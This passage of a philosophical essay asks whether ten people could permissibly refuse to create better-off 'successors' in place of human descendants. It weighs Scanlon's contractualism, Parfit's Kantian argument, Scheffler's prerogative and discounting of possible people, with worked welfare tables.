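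Scanlon now says that a person who objects to a principle has to take everyone's opposing reasons into account. The lone stranger's reason to be saved balances the reason of one of the five, but the other four also have reasons, which make it unreasonable for him to insist on being saved instead. Scanlon thinks numbers count only among relevant reasons, and that a stranger's momentary enjoyment is not relevant to whether we should relieve someone's severe pain. So on his view we should still rescue Jones from the transmitter room, however many strangers would lose a moment's enjoyment.

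The change makes no difference to the ten, because the successors still have no reasons that could be added together. Scanlon's discussion of demanding duties helps the ten more. Parfit had taken Scanlon to hold that you cannot reasonably reject a principle on the grounds that it burdens you if every alternative would burden someone else much more. Suppose Grey could give White an organ, which would shorten Grey's life by a few years and lengthen White's by many. Parfit's reading seems to imply that Grey must give up the organ, though most people think he may keep it.

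Scanlon replies that we should ask what it would be like to live under such a principle, as well as what it would do in one case. If people could demand an organ whenever they would benefit from it more than its owner, nobody could count on keeping any organ, and White might soon have to hand his on to someone else. People have strong reasons to want security against such demands.

The ten can use the same argument. Under a duty to create successors whenever the gain is large enough, a loss of 20 points might be only the first of several. The successors would have the duty too, and those with 200 points might have to make sacrifices for beings who could live at 500. So even if we let successors have a say, we could not assume that they would support the duty. But the argument works only against a duty that imposes losses. People would not face this insecurity if they had to create successors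 only when nobody would lose anything, as in COSTLESS.

### Objecting on behalf of a position

Personal reasons alone may be enough to condemn the selfish energy policy. In a reply to Parfit that Martin quotes, Scanlon says the relevant objections are those "that any individual would have in virtue of being in a certain position". Someone might be in the position of living with floods and heat because of an earlier generation's policy. Scanlon does not find it obvious that she would have no objection just because she owes her existence to the policy, though he admits that he has no worked-out view.

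Rahul Kumar has worked out a view of this kind. He thinks we can ask what parents owe to their future children without knowing who those children will be, just as we can ask what employers owe to their employees without knowing who the employees are. In Boonin's case of Wilma, taking the pills is a minor burden for anyone in the position of a parent, while a high risk of disability is a serious burden for anyone in the position of a future child. So a principle permitting Wilma's choice is open to reasonable rejection, without our having to mention that her actual child would not otherwise have existed.

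If we apply this to the ten, it matters how they refuse. Anyone in the position of the next generation would have 80 points in ORDINARY and 200 in COSTLY. This difference of 120 is much larger than the 20 that each of the ten would lose, so it seems that the next generation could reject a principle permitting ORDINARY. But if the ten choose END, nobody will ever be in that position. The ten would therefore be free to have no successors, but not to have human children, much as on Frick's view.

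In *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, Katz accepts that reasoning about positions can explain why Wilma acts wrongly, but doubts that it shows she wrongs her child. In his example, the child, Pebbles, is blind but glad to be alive. Wilma has to justify her choice to Pebbles herself. Pebbles can cite her blindness as a reason against the choice, but if Wilma had chosen otherwise, Pebbles would never have existed, and so would have had no music and no loving mother. It would be reasonable for her to accept what Wilma did.

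Katz contrasts this with a drunk driver who swerves along a quiet road at night but regains control and passes another car safely. The man in the other car can complain even though he is unhurt, because the driver put him at risk with no benefit to him that could make up for the danger.

Rivka Weinberg argues on Pebbles's behalf that existing is not a benefit, because nobody can go without it, so Pebbles should not weigh it against her blindness. Katz replies that it is arbitrary to blame Wilma's choice for the bad things in Pebbles's life without also crediting it for the good things. He accepts Finneron-Burns's suggestion that Pebbles could reasonably judge the matter either way, but concludes that it is then unclear whether Wilma wronged her.

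The descendants in ORDINARY have a weaker case than Pebbles. They are not blind, and they live as well as their parents did. They could complain only that other people would have lived better in their place.

Martin argues that the appeal to positions is unstable. If the objection belongs to the position itself, or to a "type" of person, then contractualism is about what we owe to types, when it was supposed to be about what we owe to people. The objection could instead belong to a particular person, because of how people of her type fare. But if she herself has lost nothing, she is not objecting on her own behalf, and Martin thinks the Impersonalist Restriction excludes her objection.

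Martin supports this with a medical case. We can fund an expensive treatment for a painful disease, or a cheaper, less effective one that leaves money for other care. The two treatments suit different patients, and nobody could have both. "The future patient" does worse if we fund the cheaper treatment. But an actual patient who can have only that treatment has a strong interest in our funding it, which we overlook when we speak only of "the future patient". We overlook something similar when we speak of "the next generation", since the human descendants could exist only in ORDINARY.

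Kumar might reply that we don't yet know who the future people will be, and that under uncertainty we should consider general positions. Martin accepts this for the patients if we can't tell which treatment each will need. Each patient might need either, so both possibilities matter to her. But the two energy policies lead to different people, so anyone who would exist under one would not exist under the other. The same is true of the ten's descendants and the successors. If Martin is right, contractualists may have to treat damage to the future as an impersonal wrong, or find an objection that does not compare future people with anyone else. Someone born into misery might have such an objection, but it is hard to see how a descendant with 80 points could.

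### Who is left to object?

A refusal might still wrong people who do exist. In the example the ten have 80 points in END, but a real last generation would grow old with nobody younger to grow its food or look after it. If END left the ten at 50 instead, each of them would be better off in COSTLY, at 60, and could reject a principle that let everyone refuse. This is a good objection to having nobody come next, but it is a reason to prefer successors to human children only if successors would give the ten better support.

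It also establishes little about what any one person must do. If nine of the ten raise successors, the tenth person's refusal hardly affects anyone's old age. Scanlon thinks that an act with trivial effects can still be wrong if it violates a fair practice that people need to avoid a serious harm. He also thinks people ought to help establish such a practice where none exists. On this view, the tenth person might owe a share of the cost of looking after the old, but she could pay it without raising a successor.

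Other people may have projects that depend on future generations. A scientist who has spent her life on a cure that will take another century might see her work come to nothing if the ten choose END. Her disappointment would be personal even if what she cares about is impersonal. Finneron-Burns discusses a more sinister example, which Göran Duus-Otterström suggested to her. In Margaret Atwood's novel *Oryx and Crake*, Crake sets out to wipe out humanity for the sake of the environment. This cause might be so central to his life that he has a personal reason to pursue it. Finneron-Burns replies that even if he does, his victims surely have a stronger reason not to be killed.

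The scientist wants nothing so terrible, but we have to weigh her reason in the same way. In COSTLY, Scanlon's revised test would require her to take into account what all nine others would lose. In COSTLESS, she faces almost no opposition, and her disappointment might be enough to make choosing END wrong. But it would not be a reason against ORDINARY if human descendants could finish her work. Other people's projects might require human descendants. A poet who writes for future readers of her own language could object to a world containing only successors with no interest in that language.

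Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that ending human history, even if everyone agreed to it, would wrong our forebears who "sacrificed life, limb and livelihood for the good of posterity", because it would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. The argument is meant for people who accept the No Complainants Claim, with the dead as the complainants. It also fits Scanlon's theory, since he counts people who have existed among those we can wrong.

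Their Unfinished Business Account applies when someone makes a great sacrifice that she has no duty to make, and reasonably judges that it will enable another person to achieve a greater good. If the other person then fails to promote that good, he wrongs her. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff does seem to have wronged Michael, even though Michael had no duty to help him.

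Finneron-Burns objects that Jeff's duty is supposed to rest on trust, and that trust requires an agreement, which we cannot have made with the dead. Suppose I give my neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will pay for their children's education, and they spend it on a new kitchen. She thinks they have not betrayed my trust. Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray it but may be justified. The neighbours had a reason to make the most of my sacrifice, but giving up the kitchen would be a sacrifice of their own, which they have a prerogative to refuse.

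This answer only partly removes the difficulty, because nobody can turn down an inheritance that shaped the world before she was born. Jeff could presumably have turned down the liver, and the neighbours could have returned the money. If sacrifices create duties without anyone's agreement, each generation can impose duties on the next by making sacrifices nobody asked for.

Finneron-Burns also asks how much we have to do before a past sacrifice counts as worthwhile. The ten, who live well, could say that their forebears' sacrifices have already paid off. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that this is a matter of degree, and that it is always better to make a sacrifice more worthwhile. Finneron-Burns's remaining objection is that they beg the question by assuming that people benefit from being created. They admit that they think a good life is good for the person who lives it. But they argue that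 we owe it to the dead to create future people, because the sacrifices of the dead would achieve more if those people lived, and not that we owe it to the future people themselves.

The reply about degrees takes the argument further than Kaczmarek and Beard needed. If more good always makes past sacrifices more worthwhile, the dead have some complaint against ORDINARY as well as END, because COSTLESS would do far more good than either. The ten cannot easily answer that their forebears died for human grandchildren, since Kaczmarek and Beard hold that the duty follows from moral reasons and not from the wishes of the person who made the sacrifice. The ten could say instead that the account covers only goods that the person making the sacrifice reasonably expected to make possible, and few people who died for posterity can have expected successors with 200 points.

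Kaczmarek and Beard also limit what we owe the dead. Nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than the dead made, and what we owe them should broadly fit our long-term interests and our idea of a good life. The first limit does little to help the ten in COSTLY, because someone who gave her life gave up much more than 20 points. The second helps them if raising human children is central to the lives they want, and they could then choose ORDINARY with a fairly clear conscience. To defend END in the same way, they would have to say that leaving nobody behind was part of their idea of a good life.

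## Could each person rationally agree to successors, and rationally object?

Scanlon tests principles by whether people could reasonably reject them. Parfit thought we could also test them by whether people could rationally choose them, and he argued that everyone could rationally choose the principles that make things go best. If he was right, the ten might have a duty to create the successors in COSTLY even though each of them could rationally object.

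In Scanlon's theory, "reasonable" is a moral standard that compares one person's objection with other people's, while whether a choice is rational depends on all the chooser's reasons. Parfit set aside ignorance and mistakes, so on his account someone could rationally choose whatever she would have sufficient reason to choose if she knew the relevant facts.

A rational objection may be unreasonable. In the collapsing wreckage, you could rationally want the rescuers to save your leg, but you could not reasonably reject a principle that required them to save Black's life first. People can also rationally accept a loss that nobody could reasonably demand of them. Grey could rationally give White an organ, even if he could reasonably reject a principle that required him to.

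### Sufficient reasons on both sides

We often have sufficient reason to do either what is impartially best or what is best for ourselves, as the choice between your leg and Black's life illustrates. Parfit explained this by distinguishing two points of view. From an impartial point of view, everyone's welfare gives us equally strong reasons, but from our own, we have stronger reasons to care about ourselves and the people we love.

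Parfit rejected the philosopher Henry Sidgwick's stronger claim that we always have sufficient reason to do what is best for ourselves. He thought impartial reasons are sometimes strong enough to make the selfish choice irrational. But he agreed that we always have sufficient reason to do what is impartially best. On his view, you could rationally give up your life to save two strangers.

So each of the ten could rationally agree to COSTLY for the sake of a hundred excellent lives. She could probably also rationally object, because she would lose 20 points.

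It is harder to object rationally in COSTLESS. Parfit denied that desires themselves give us reasons, so if one of the ten just didn't want successors, that would not be a reason to refuse them. Since her 80 points already take any distress into account, she would need a personal reason that did not concern her own welfare, such as a special concern for the human children she would otherwise have. Parfit accepted that people have some reasons of this sort, so he could not rule out a rational objection to COSTLESS.

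### What the Consent Principle forbids

Parfit found in Kant what he called the Consent Principle, that it is wrong to treat people in ways they could not rationally consent to. This principle explains why the rescuers ought to save Black's life rather than your leg. You could rationally consent to losing your leg, but Black, if she is young and can expect a good life, could not rationally consent to dying so that you could keep it.

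The principle would seldom forbid creating successors. Each of the ten could rationally consent to falling from 80 points to 60, and successors with 200 points could rationally consent to being created. Successors who would live in agony could not rationally consent, so the principle rightly forbids creating them. Parfit argued more generally that everyone could rationally consent to any treatment that would make things go best.

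Parfit added that someone might be unable to consent rationally to bearing a great burden that gave greater total benefits to people better off than her. The ten are in a somewhat similar position, since the successors in COSTLY would be much better off than they are. But Parfit thought that such a burden might also make the outcome worse. Prioritarians who use square roots still rank COSTLY far above ORDINARY, so the ten could use this point only with a much stronger priority for the worse off.

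The principle is about what people could rationally accept, so it may permit an act even if somebody actually refuses. In one of Parfit's cases, a runaway train will kill five people unless we open a trapdoor and drop White in front of it. He thought White could rationally give her life to save the five, so the principle doesn't rule out dropping her without asking. If doing that would be wrong, as many people believe, it must be wrong for some other reason.

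In *Responses*, Parfit pointed to a separate Rights Principle, on which everyone has rights not to be treated in certain ways without their actual consent. Such a right could protect one of the ten from being forced to raise successors, or from being killed to make room for them. It is less clear that the right would let her stop others from raising them.

The Consent Principle permits the ten to refuse to create successors, as well as to create them, because if they refuse, there are no successors whom they have treated in any way. The principle can require large sacrifices when the people affected do exist. In a variant of the wreckage case, you must choose between saving your own leg and saving Black's life. Black could not rationally consent to your saving your leg, so the principle implies that you must give it up. Parfit thought this might be hard to believe, and suggested that we could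 weaken the principle. Treating people in a way to which they could not rationally consent would then count strongly against an act, but there might be limits on the sacrifices anyone has to make. The principle permits the ten to refuse even without this change.

### Parfit's Kantian argument

Parfit then moved from consenting to particular acts to choosing principles for everyone. In outline, his argument runs as follows:

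1. We ought to act on the principles that every person could rationally choose for everyone to accept.
2. A person who knows the facts can rationally choose anything she has sufficient reason to choose.
3. Every person has sufficient reason to choose the principles that would make things go best if everyone accepted them.
4. No other principles are ones that every person has sufficient reason to choose.

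The conclusion is rule consequentialism, the view that we ought to act on the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. The first premise is Parfit's revision of Kant's test. Under Kant's original test, each of us must act only on maxims that we could ourselves will to be universal laws.

According to the review *On What Matters, Volumes 1 and 2*, these lectures became the second and third parts of Parfit's later book. That book, as quoted in Philosophy Now's *On What Matters by Derek Parfit*, concludes that an act is wrong when it breaks a principle that is "optimific, uniquely universally willable, and not reasonably rejectable". Principles are optimific in this sense if things would go best when everyone acted on them, whereas the lectures are about what would happen if everyone accepted them. The two wordings can give different results, because people may accept a principle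 but fail to follow it, and accepting it may make them anxious or resentful.

Parfit supported the third premise by imagining how much good a single choice of principles could do. Suppose a rich person could give up $10,000 to bring $1 trillion to the world's worst-off people. Even if she gave a stranger's welfare only a millionth of the weight she gave her own, she would have sufficient reason to do so, since the benefit to others would be more than a hundred million times her loss. Each person in Parfit's test similarly imagines choosing principles for many billions of people, now and in the future. A woman called Blue knows that the best principles would lead to early deaths for her and the people she loves, but Parfit thought she could rationally choose them because they would save several million others from dying young.

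He did not claim that Blue must choose those principles. Perhaps she could also rationally choose principles that would save her and her family. But the test requires principles that everyone could rationally choose, and the people who would die under the principles that save Blue's family could not rationally choose them. For the same reason, the ten could have a duty to create successors even if each of them could rationally object to it. Refusing would then be wrong even though they had sufficient reason to refuse.

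Douglas Portmore objected that rule consequentialism sometimes requires acts that we lack sufficient reason to do. He imagined a climate disaster that we could prevent only if nearly everyone made large sacrifices, but nobody else would make them. Parfit replied that the best rules would not require sacrifices that did no good. This reply might excuse one of the ten if the successors needed help from all ten to survive. But in COSTLY she can raise ten successors whatever the others do, so her sacrifice would do some good.

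### Who could not choose a permission to refuse?

The argument has a gap when we apply it to creating people. Parfit defended the fourth premise by claiming that any principles far from the best would be much worse for some people. These people would have both personal and impartial reasons against such principles, so they could not rationally choose them.

In COSTLY, a duty to create the successors conflicts with a principle that permits people to refuse. If the ten refuse, the people who would have gained most from the duty never exist. Each of the ten has impartial reasons to choose the duty and personal reasons to choose the permission, so she could rationally choose either. Any human descendants in ORDINARY would also have a strong personal reason to choose the permission, because they would not exist without it. Everyone could then rationally choose either principle. Parfit acknowledged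 that his formula would have unacceptable implications if everyone could rationally choose two or more seriously conflicting principles.

But if the ten create the successors, a hundred more people's choices count. None of the successors could rationally choose the permission, because under the duty they have very good lives and the world is much better. So whether everyone could rationally choose the permission depends on whether the ten have used it. Frick found the same problem in actualism. Parfit could avoid it by counting everyone who might have existed, but that would give people who never exist a veto over what actual people may do.

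The gap closes in COSTLESS if the ten have no personal reasons to refuse. They could not then rationally choose a permission that would let things go much worse, so the argument implies that they have a duty to create the successors. If they do have such reasons, such as a special concern for human children, the gap may remain.

### From 20 points to an early death

According to the third premise, nobody's personal reasons are ever strong enough to make it irrational to choose the best principles. We can test this by increasing what the ten lose. Suppose one of them decides for the whole group between END and a version of COSTLY. She has to weigh her own loss against the net gain to everyone else, which is the successors' 20,000 points minus what the other nine lose. The last column shows the least weight she could give each point of other people's welfare, relative to a point of her own,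 for that gain to outweigh her loss.

| Loss to each of the ten | Welfare left | Total welfare | Weight needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 20,600 | about 1/990 |
| 50, through an early death | 30 | 20,300 | about 1/390 |
| 79 | 1 | 20,010 | about 1/240 |

Even when the ten lose nearly everything, each of them can rationally agree without caring very much about others. But someone who gave others only a millionth of the weight she gave herself could not rationally agree to any of these options. She would need about 100,000 successors at 200 each to justify a loss of 20 points, about 250,000 to justify the early death, and 395,000 to justify the loss of 79. So if we accept only this very weak assumption about people's reasons, the premise depends on the enormous numbers in Parfit's thought experiment, not on anything that happens in COSTLY.

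The numbers may also understate her reasons to stay alive. An early death would end her friendships and leave her plans unfinished, and if all ten died, she would also lose the people she loves. The points are meant to include such losses, but someone might care about her children's deaths for good reasons that go far beyond the effect on her own welfare.

A more serious difficulty is that the people Blue would save already have lives to lose, or will have them. It seems plausible that she could rationally die to save a million others from dying young. It is much less obvious that she could rationally die so that a million happy people could exist who would otherwise never have lived. Parfit said that anyone who rejects his third premise must claim that some of us have no reason at all to care about strangers' suffering and deaths. The ten could care a great deal about both and still reject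 the premise here, because if they refuse to create successors, there will be no successors to suffer or die.

A follower of McMahan could reply that there is at least a weak reason to create happy people, and that this reason would be sufficient if there were enough successors. A follower of Frick would deny that there is any such reason. She would then also have to deny that COSTLY is best in Parfit's sense, since he used "best" to mean the outcome that everyone has the strongest impartial reasons to want. Parfit's argument would then not show that she has a duty to create successors.

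### Would the best principles let people refuse?

Even if creating successors makes things go best, the best principles might not require everyone to do it. Parfit agreed with Sidgwick that things would probably go worse if everyone believed they must always do whatever has the best results. Parfit also said that Kant did nothing wrong by having no children, although we could not rationally want everyone to do the same. We can all accept a principle that permits people not to have children, because plenty of people will have them anyway.

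A permission to refuse successors could work in the same way. Suppose that some people would raise successors badly if forced to, and that those successors would have worse lives. If one of the ten refused and the others willingly raised ten successors each, total welfare would be 18,620. A duty that everyone obeyed would produce less than this if the successors' average welfare fell below about 180. If five of the ten refused, the total would be 10,700, and the duty would produce more unless the successors' average fell to about 101. If all ten refused and had no descendants, almost any duty that gave the successors lives worth living would produce more welfare.

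The best permission would therefore probably let a person refuse as long as enough others were willing to create successors. Parfit thought that some of the best rules should be conditional in this way, because we should judge a rule by what happens when different numbers of people follow it. A rule that excused everybody as soon as a few people failed to do their part would be bad. This reasoning supports an individual who doesn't want to raise successors, but it gives little support to a generation that wants to refuse together.

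There may also need to be a limit on how much anyone must give up. Suppose the ten fall to 1 point each so that a hundred successors can have 200 each, and those successors then face the same demand. If they also accept 1 point each so that another hundred can have 200, total welfare rises by only 100, from 20,010 to 20,110, while the average falls from about 182 to 96. If every later generation did the same, only the last generation would live well. People who care only about the total might still approve, but on many other rankings the best principles would let somebody refuse.

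The ten could not defend a permission to refuse by claiming a right to refuse. Parfit held that people choosing principles can't appeal to their beliefs about which acts are wrong, because that would make the test circular. If an act is wrong because nobody could rationally choose to permit it, its wrongness can't also be the reason nobody could choose to permit it. The ten may still appeal to the facts that would support such a right, like the insecurity that Scanlon thought demanding duties would cause.

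### Consent and claims

Parfit's argument also fails if all reasons come from our desires or our own interests, since there would then be no principles that everyone could rationally choose. But the ten don't need to accept that view of reasons. Adams (1989), in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?*, agrees with Parfit that people can rationally do what is worse for themselves for the sake of an achievement or other people's good, but strongly disagrees with Parfit's case for making our reasons more impersonal.

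That case includes an example of poor fishermen with declining stocks. Each can feed his own children slightly better by catching more, but if they all do so, all their children are much worse fed. Adams replies that common-sense morality already tells the fishermen to restrict their catch together. The ten are in a different position, whoever is right about the fishermen. If they all refuse COSTLY, they and the people they love get exactly what they hoped for. Putting their own people first has not defeated its purpose, so they don't have that reason to be more impartial.

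Hurley and Weinberg (2015) argue in *Whose Problem Is Non-Identity?* that Parfit wrongly allows only two kinds of reason to bear on what a person could rationally consent to, namely what is good for her and what is good overall. Many of Kant's followers think people also have claims on one another not to be treated in certain ways, even if the treatment benefits them. Actual consent matters because it can make permissible an act that would otherwise violate such a claim. If a surgeon improves a sleeping woman's nose without asking her, he wrongs her even if she likes the result.

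Hurley and Weinberg apply this to people whom we create. Parfit imagined a fourteen-year-old girl who has a child and gives it a bad start in life, though its life is worth living. He answered the suggestion that she violates the child's rights by arguing that the child would waive them, because it is glad to be alive. Hurley and Weinberg reply that being glad to exist doesn't waive a claim. Parfit himself thought the child could be glad to exist and still agree that its mother ought to have waited, and they see no reason why it could not also agree that she wronged it.

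This is a good objection to relying on the Consent Principle alone. Successors created as slaves might be glad to exist if they had 200 points each, so the principle might permit creating them, but they could still complain of being enslaved. Parfit could appeal to his Rights Principle, which forbids some treatment without actual consent. But nobody can consent before she exists, so he would still have to say which rights a person has at the start of her life and why she does not waive them by being glad to exist.

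The objection doesn't show that the ten must create anyone, because if they refuse, no successor exists whose claims they could violate. Hurley and Weinberg note that a standard of doing the best we can for future people ignores the interests of current people, and that many would reject it as unreasonably demanding. They don't say exactly what standard should replace it, but they suggest that the replacement would depend partly on whether we could easily do better for future people. This might count against choosing ORDINARY when COSTLESS is available. The human descendants would still have to show that living at 80 points violated some claim of theirs.

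Hurley and Weinberg accept that having a different child later can be better overall, and that this can be a legitimate reason to wait. They can therefore accept that the ten have some reason to create the successors. They would dispute Parfit's first premise if it means that we can find out what is wrong without considering people's claims on one another. Parfit acknowledged that once we set aside our beliefs about wrongness, we should expect to reach consequentialist conclusions.

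Parfit thought that people who wanted to avoid such conclusions should appeal directly to their moral beliefs, as Sidgwick did, or use Scanlon's test of reasonable rejection. He also said that we could justifiably reject his own theory if it conflicted too often with our intuitions. The ten may therefore count their belief that they can refuse COSTLY as some evidence against his formula, if they still believe it after considering how much good they would be turning down.

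## How much may people refuse to give up?

The ten could accept that COSTLY would be far better than ORDINARY, and that this gives them a strong impersonal reason to create the successors, but still say that morality can't require so much of them. People often make this complaint about standard consequentialism, which requires people always to do what is best. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains, critics also accuse it of permitting too much, such as killing one innocent person to save two. If the ten object that a duty to create successors demands too much, they have to say how much morality can require people to give up.

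### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, gave an answer that we can apply to the numbers. He proposed an "agent-centred prerogative", which lets each person give her own interests a certain multiple of the weight she gives other people's. If we call the multiple M, she may refuse to bring about a better outcome as long as

improvement in the outcome ≤ M × her own sacrifice

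She may also make the sacrifice if she wants to. Scheffler did not choose a value for M, and he later called the mathematical precision artificial. But he preferred this approach to a rule that made people serve the general good half the time and left them free the other half. Such a rule would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist.

COSTLY is better than ORDINARY by 19,000 points. Suppose one of the ten people has the casting vote between the two outcomes. She would give up only 20 points herself, so she may vote for ORDINARY only if M is at least 950. If she may also count what the other nine would give up, the total is 200 points and M need only be 95. Scheffler gives the prerogative to individuals, but he means it to cover their commitments and personal relationships, so she could perhaps count the others' losses if they are her friends. M also need only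 be 95 if each person decides only for herself whether to have one human descendant at 80 or raise ten successors at 200, because raising the successors would be better by 1,900 points and she would give up 20.

If M is 950, you may refuse to give up a month of your life to give a stranger another 79 years. If M is 95, you may refuse to give up ten months for the same gain. Many people would accept refusing to give up ten months, but refusing to give up one is harder to defend. So the prerogative is a fairly plausible defence for someone who declines to raise successors herself, and a weaker one for someone who blocks the whole project to save herself 20 points.

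In an essay added to the book's revised edition, Scheffler compared the agent's sacrifice with the "total net loss to others" instead of the difference between the outcomes. If people lose something only when they end up worse off than they would have been, successors who never exist lose nothing, so under this wording the ten may refuse whatever the value of M. But they would then be relying on a person-affecting view and would not need a prerogative. We have to use Scheffler's original wording to find out what the prerogative adds.

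The ten would sacrifice nothing by choosing COSTLESS over ORDINARY, so M has nothing to multiply. ORDINARY is worse by 19,200 points, so they may not choose it, whatever the value of M. They may not choose END either, even if successors are impossible, because ORDINARY is 800 points better than END and requires no greater sacrifice. This apparent duty to have children depends on the assumption that parents sacrifice nothing by having them. If M is 95, a loss of less than one point each would be enough to permit the ten to have no descendants.

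The ten might say that they make a sacrifice in COSTLESS that isn't included in their 80 points. Scheffler considers people's projects as well as their interests, and he counts a narrower range of morally acceptable options as part of the burden of a duty. A couple whose main project was to raise human children would lose something in COSTLESS even if they were no less happy. But with M at 95, that loss would have to be about as bad for each of the ten as losing 20 points, so a mild preference for human company would not be enough.

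### A licence to harm?

Kagan, in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, objected that Scheffler's prerogative would also permit people to harm others for their own benefit, because it depends only on how much others lose and not on who causes the loss. Most of us believe we needn't pay $10,000 to save a stranger's life. But if M is large enough to permit us to keep the money, it also seems to permit a man to kill his rich uncle to inherit $10,000.

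The same objection applies to the ten. Suppose they have already created the successors and could recover their 20 points each by killing some of them at the start of their lives. With M at 95, the prerogative would permit them to kill more than ninety. So a prerogative large enough to let them refuse COSTLY would also let them undo most of it.

Scheffler replied that Kagan's example treats the money someone gives up as all that he gives up. Someone who kills his uncle gets the money but also fear, shame and the risk of prison, so he would give up little of real value by not killing him, whereas someone who pays to save a stranger just loses $10,000. Kagan's defenders can imagine a murderer who has no conscience and will never be caught. Scheffler answered that a lack of qualms doesn't show that the murder would be good for the murderer, and that a world where people routinely killed for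 gain would be catastrophic. But he admitted that the prerogative applies to acts one at a time, and that no single murder has such consequences.

Scheffler therefore considered adding a condition to the prerogative, so that people may favour themselves only if they do not harm others in pursuit of an outcome that is less than the best. Critics might say that any reason for this condition is also a reason against harming people when that would produce the best outcome, which his theory permits. Scheffler replied that a rule against harming people is easier to teach and obey than a rule requiring us to prevent harm. That makes harm a sensible place to draw the line if morality is going to permit some selfish choices and forbid others, but it gives no reason to forbid harm that does the most good.

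This condition favors the ten, since refusing to create successors harms no successors, while killing existing ones does. But it gives the ten less than a right to refuse, because on Scheffler's theory anyone may always bring about the best outcome, even by harming the people who stand in the way.

Kagan also doubted that Scheffler had justified the prerogative. Scheffler argued that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value, and that a moral theory can respect this by not always requiring them to do what is best. Kagan asked why the fact that people favor themselves should show that they may, since the same reasoning would permit complete selfishness. He thought it might be more promising to argue that commitments and close relationships are valuable, and that people can have them only if morality leaves some room for partiality, but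 he was not sure this would work. If it does, it protects the ten's family lives better than it protects their 20 points.

### More successors, larger demands

The example has only a hundred successors. If the ten could create N successors with 200 points each, and would still lose a total of 200 points themselves, COSTLY would be better than ORDINARY by 200N − 1,000 points. They could then permissibly refuse only if M were at least N − 5, which is 999,995 for a million successors. So for any value of M, refusing would be wrong if there were enough successors.

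In *Moral demands and the far future*, Mogensen (2020) argues that we already face this problem. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and always supports at least a billion people, ten million billion people could live in that time. Nick Bostrom has calculated that, on these figures, reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point does as much good as saving a hundred million lives. Suppose you could achieve a slightly larger reduction by giving up your life. Scheffler's prerogative would let you refuse only if it allowed you to give your own life more than a hundred million times the weight of a stranger's.

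The multiple M becomes much larger if we give even a 1% chance to estimates on which our descendants settle other stars and run minds on computers. Mogensen considers a value above 10²⁰. But anyone who could give her own life that much extra weight could refuse a risk of death far smaller than that of driving to the supermarket, even if taking the risk would certainly save billions of people. We can't make M large enough to let people refuse sacrifices for the far future without also letting them neglect people alive today.

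Defenders of demanding theories sometimes blame the state of the world. Elizabeth Ashford, for example, argues that utilitarianism asks so much of us because extreme poverty keeps the world in a constant emergency. Mogensen replies with a simple model that economists use to work out how much each generation should save. Every generation is the same size, everyone in it is equally well off, and a given percentage increase in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor. The best share of output to save is then roughly

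(r − δ) / r

where r is the return on savings and δ is the chance of extinction in each period. If r is 4% and δ is 0.1%, people should save about 97.5% of everything they produce. Nobody in this world is in an emergency, yet the present generation has to live on almost nothing because savings can do so much good later. The ten are in a similar position, since they live well and the demand on them comes from an opportunity.

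The economist Partha Dasgupta suggests caring more about inequality, since later generations will probably be richer than we are. This would cut the figure to about 49% or less. But it would also increase what the well off owe to the poor today. On Dasgupta's least extreme version, someone who spends $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of that to prevent a 1% fall in consumption for someone who lives on $360.

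Another response is to drop the fixed multiple. Tim Mulgan's *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) raises a new objection to Scheffler's prerogative and replaces it with one that does not relate values and sacrifices proportionally. Scheffler asked whether some sacrifices are too great for morality ever to require. If 20 points were such a sacrifice, the ten could refuse COSTLY however many successors it contained. But this cap on sacrifice would also let one of them refuse to give up 20 points to save a billion existing people from early deaths, which seems much harder to accept. The cap is more plausible if it applies only to creating people.

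Large numbers are less of a problem for people who accept the procreation asymmetry. Mogensen points out that they too must care about a vast future, because it may contain so much misery. Infantile Tay-Sachs disease now affects one newborn in 320,000 in the United States. At that rate, it would strike more than thirty billion children over ten million billion lives. But this is a reason to prevent suffering, and the ten add no suffering by refusing to create happy successors.

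### Counting possible people for less

Letting people refuse usually leaves somebody worse off. *Intuitions and the Demands of Consequentialism* describes the philosopher David Sobel's reversal of the demandingness objection. Joe could save Sally's life by giving her a kidney. If he must do so, morality is demanding for Joe, but if he may refuse, it is demanding for Sally, who dies. When the ten refuse to create successors, nobody is in Sally's position. This is a reason to let them give less weight to successors who may never exist than to strangers who need their help.

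Dasgupta made a proposal of this kind. According to Heyd (1992), in *Genethics*, he coined the term "genesis problem" for choices about how many people there should be. In its pure form nobody exists yet, as when God considers whether to create the first humans. The ten face an impure version, since they already exist and have interests of their own. Dasgupta held that people in this position may discount the welfare of possible people. In its simplest form, the idea is that they may rank futures by

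welfare of actual people + d × welfare of possible people

where d is between 0 and 1, and actual people are those who exist at the time of the choice. The table applies this formula to the ten.

| Option | d = 1 | d = 1/50 | d = 1/200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| END | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| ORDINARY | 1,600 | 816 | 804 |
| COSTLY | 20,600 | 1,000 | 700 |
| COSTLESS | 20,800 | 1,200 | 900 |

ORDINARY ranks above COSTLY once d falls below 1/96. Here the discount works much like Scheffler's multiplier but avoids some of the multiplier's worst results. Strangers who already exist count in full, so the discount doesn't permit anyone to kill an uncle or let billions die. Successors also count in full once they exist, so the ten may not kill them to get their points back.

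But the discount shouldn't apply to suffering. If d is 1/200, a hundred successors in agony at −200 each would count for only −100. The ten could then create them to gain just over 10 points each. A better version would discount only the happiness of possible people, which is close to McMahan's view that we have weaker reasons to create happy people than to avoid creating miserable ones.

The ten could justify refusing COSTLESS in this way only if they set d at zero for happy lives. Heyd, who gives weight only to actual people, comes close to that position. He holds that nobody could owe it to anyone to continue the human race, and that procreation makes moral relations possible but is not itself a duty.

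### What a duty to have children would ask

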